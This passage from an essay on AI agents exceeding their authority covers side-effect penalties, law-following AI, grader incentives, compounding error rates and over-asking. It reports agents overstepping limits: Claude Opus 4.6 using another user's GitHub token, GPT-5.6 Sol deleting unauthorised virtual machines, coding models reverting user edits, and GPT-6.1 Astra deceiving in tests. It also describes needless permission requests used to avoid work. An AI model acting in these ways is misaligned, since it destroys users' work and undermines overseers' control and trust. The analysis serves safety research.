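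Anthropic reported similar problems in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, saying the model was sometimes too eager in internal use. For example, the model found a GitHub access token and used it, knowing it belonged to another user. Such anecdotes can't be used to compare how often Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do this.

Academic tests compare a wider range of models, though older ones. Li and colleagues' December 2025 paper, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested twelve models in 40 workplace scenarios where breaking a rule would help them reach a performance target. The models' violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the twelve fell between 30% and 50%. Most of these violations would not count as side effects in the narrow sense, but the cause is similar, since the agent gives up a constraint to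 reach a goal.

### Penalising side effects

Researchers were working on this problem before language models could use computers. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. Nobody can list every vase in advance, so the idea was to penalise change in general:

total reward = task reward − λ × change from a baseline

Here λ (lambda) sets how much weight the agent should give to side effects, and the baseline is the situation it compares the result with.

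The hard part is measuring how much an agent changes. Suppose an agent has to free disk space and earns one point per gigabyte. It can delete 400 cache files, which programs can create again, and free 10 gigabytes, or delete 120 family photographs and free 12. Without a penalty, it deletes the photographs. If the penalty is 0.01 points per changed file, deleting the cache files scores 10 − 4 = 6 and deleting the photographs scores 12 − 1.2 = 10.8. The agent still deletes the photographs, because the penalty for deleting a photograph is the same as for deleting a cache file.

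Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a better measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to reach other goals, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over the other goals of | ability after the action − ability after doing nothing |

Two other goals are printing a family album and building a program. The agent's ability to reach each goal is scored from 0 to 1, and both scores are 1 if the agent does nothing.

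| | Delete the cache | Delete the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 12 |
| Ability to print the album | 1 | 0 |
| Ability to build the program | 0.9 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total with λ = 5 | 9.5 | 7 |

Now the agent deletes the cache. Nobody had to tell it that photographs matter, only that it should remain able to do various other things. The weight λ still has to be chosen carefully, because below about 2.2 the agent deletes the photographs, and above 100 it scores best by doing nothing.

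The penalty uses the absolute value of the change, so an agent is penalized as much for gaining an ability as for losing one. An agent that copies an administrator's password is penalized because it can now do far more than before, even though it has changed none of the user's files. This is close to the German court's idea of integrity, which an intruder compromises by gaining the use of a system, even before changing anything in it. The match is incomplete, because an agent that reads a private letter may gain no useful ability and so receive almost no penalty.

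#### How the baseline can mislead

If the baseline is the state of the disk when the job began, which is the most obvious choice, the agent can reduce its penalty by deleting work the user saves during the job, such as a new chapter. OpenAI found a similar fault in its coding models, which reverted edits that appeared during the job.

A second option is to compare the disk with how it would look if the agent had never acted. The new chapter is then safe, because the user would have written it anyway. But suppose the task is to rescue a folder that the system will erase at midnight. The agent moves the folder, collects its reward, and deletes the folder after midnight. The disk then looks as it would have if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues described this behavior, which they call offsetting, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018).

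Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to offset. Once the agent has rescued the folder, doing nothing leaves it safe, so deleting it is penalized. The penalty can still miss delayed damage. If the agent sets a timer that will erase the photographs at midnight, it could still cancel the timer, so its ability to print the album has hardly changed and the penalty is close to zero. The agent then does nothing, which by definition carries no penalty, and the timer erases the photographs.

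No baseline in this family takes into account what the agent was allowed to do. A user who asks an agent to wipe an old disk before selling it wants a large, irreversible change, and a strong enough penalty would stop the agent from doing what she asked.

### What carried over to language models

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli showed in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that the method also works in larger simulated worlds, even with only one extra goal, chosen at random. The method is much harder to apply to a real computer, which has far more possible states and goals than anyone could evaluate. Researchers working with language models have mostly replaced the calculation with another model's judgement.

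In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), Pan and colleagues used a method fairly close to the original formula. They trained agents to play text adventures and lowered the value of each choice according to a language model's estimate of its harm. The agents behaved less harmfully but scored somewhat lower. The same year, Ruan and colleagues used a language model to imitate 36 sets of tools, from email to banking, and gave agents instructions that omitted important details. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks also uses a model to imitate tools, but with a reconstructed copy of the real files.

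OpenAI's reward for leaving a user's edits alone amounts to a side-effect term for one kind of change. For GPT-6 Astra, the company went further and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in training. The agent's actions are then compared with what the user allowed rather than with an untouched disk, so the agent may wipe the old disk when its owner asks. But a person or a model must now decide what the user allowed, a question that courts also find difficult.

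### Agents that follow the law

One answer is to train agents on the law itself. In a *Fordham Law Review* article, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose that agents in high-stakes settings be "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers would not have to translate every rule into code, because models can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. The agents could find the applicable law, follow changes in it, and ask for help in hard cases.

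The proposal would help with acts that nobody intended, such as when the workshop agent used a password it had found to log in to a supplier's price list. A law-following agent would treat the login as forbidden because a person who knowingly did the same thing would be breaking the law.

It is much less clear that an agent could apply the German IT-system right. A company's agent would have to work out how the right affects contract, data protection and criminal law, which even lawyers have not settled.

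The right would apply directly to an agent run by the police, and some of its requirements are fairly easy to check. The agent could verify that a judge's order exists, names the laptop and hasn't expired, and it could refuse to open folders that the order excludes. It would be harder to judge whether the facts point to a specific danger to life, because most of the evidence lies outside the laptop. Protecting intimate material is harder still, and a police-run agent could hardly replace the independent reviewers that the court required in 2016.

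Courts also change their minds. Because of the two opposite rulings in Amazon's case against Perplexity, an agent trained to obey the law might have refused to shop at Amazon in the spring of 2026 and agreed in the autumn, on the same facts. Human lawyers would have the same problem, but each lawyer's mistake affects only a few clients. A widely used model would repeat one reading of the law in millions of jobs. The model's developer would also have chosen that reading, and has an interest in a permissive one.

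O'Keefe and colleagues can answer that an agent can be useful without settling every open question, because it can refuse in clear cases and ask in doubtful ones. For the IT-system right, this would probably mean a few plain rules, such as leaving alone files the task doesn't need, not using login details the user didn't provide, and asking before an irreversible deletion. An agent can follow these rules without a theory of the constitution, and the companies' own norms already contain most of them.

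The AI AGENT Act, a 2026 US bill introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would require consumer agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorization from the user and to keep records of their actions. Models would not have to interpret a fundamental right, but someone would still have to decide whether the authorization covered an action.

### When finishing the task pays better

Training also rewards agents for getting things done, and this can undo the training on limits. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task, and ignoring a restriction raises its chance of finishing from 50% to 70%. The grader deducts 1 point for each overstep it detects, but it detects only one in ten. An agent that respects the restriction earns 0.5 points on average, and one that ignores it earns 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Training will then make the agent more likely to overstep. To prevent this, the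 grader would have to detect more than a fifth of oversteps, or deduct more than 2 points for each one it detects.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern. It took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it was more persistent. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When Sol couldn't find machines with those names, it substituted 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. A careless grader would accept this result because the number of deletions matched what the user had permitted. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed.

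In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over problems of this kind (Reuters, 28 September). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier with the good scores described above, so an improvement in one model does not guarantee the same in the next. The decision also shows that OpenAI was willing to delay a product over such tests. OpenAI released a later version in November, with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

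### Small error rates over many actions

Even a low error rate adds up over many actions. If an agent oversteps its limits in 0.1% of its actions, the chance that it completes 1,000 actions without overstepping is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one overstep. To bring the risk of any overstep below 1%, the agent could overstep in no more than about one action in 100,000.

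Astra's rate of serious flags in OpenAI's replay, 0.063% per task, suggests a similar risk. At that rate, a developer who assigns 20 tasks a day would reach 1,000 in ten working weeks, with roughly a 47% chance of at least one action they would strongly object to. This estimate is rough because the replay covered a single step of each task, the monitor makes mistakes, and OpenAI's own staff may use the model differently from its customers.

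The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. An agent that has misunderstood a folder will misunderstand it again the next day. If errors cluster in this way but the average rate stays the same, fewer users have any trouble, but those who do have it repeatedly. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious oversteps either way.

Most of these errors would do little lasting harm, since a user can revoke a token or restore a file. Error rates matter most for irreversible actions, where one error in 1,000 may be too many. For those actions, training can't replace a sandbox or a backup that the agent can't reach.

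### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asked about everything would rarely overstep, but it would be of little use. OpenAI treats unnecessary asking as a fault. One of its tests for GPT-5.6 checks whether an agent avoids work by asking for permission when the task is clear and no rule requires it to ask. OpenAI had earlier listed unnecessary requests for confirmation among deceptive behaviours.

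An agent should ask before acting when the question is likely to save the user more time than it takes. Suppose a question takes the user one minute to answer and a wrong deletion would lose them ten hours, or 600 minutes. If the user always spots the mistake, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 600, or about 0.17%. But if users catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, asking is worthwhile only above about 1.2%. Unnecessary questions make this worse because users get into the habit of clicking through them.

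A well-trained agent would therefore ask rarely, and mainly before actions that are both doubtful and hard to undo. Which actions require approval is partly a design choice. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has trained its models to follow a confirmation policy that developers can change for their own products. When OpenAI introduced this in March 2026, users could not yet set the policy themselves, so the firm that built an agent could decide which deletions on a customer's laptop needed the customer's approval.
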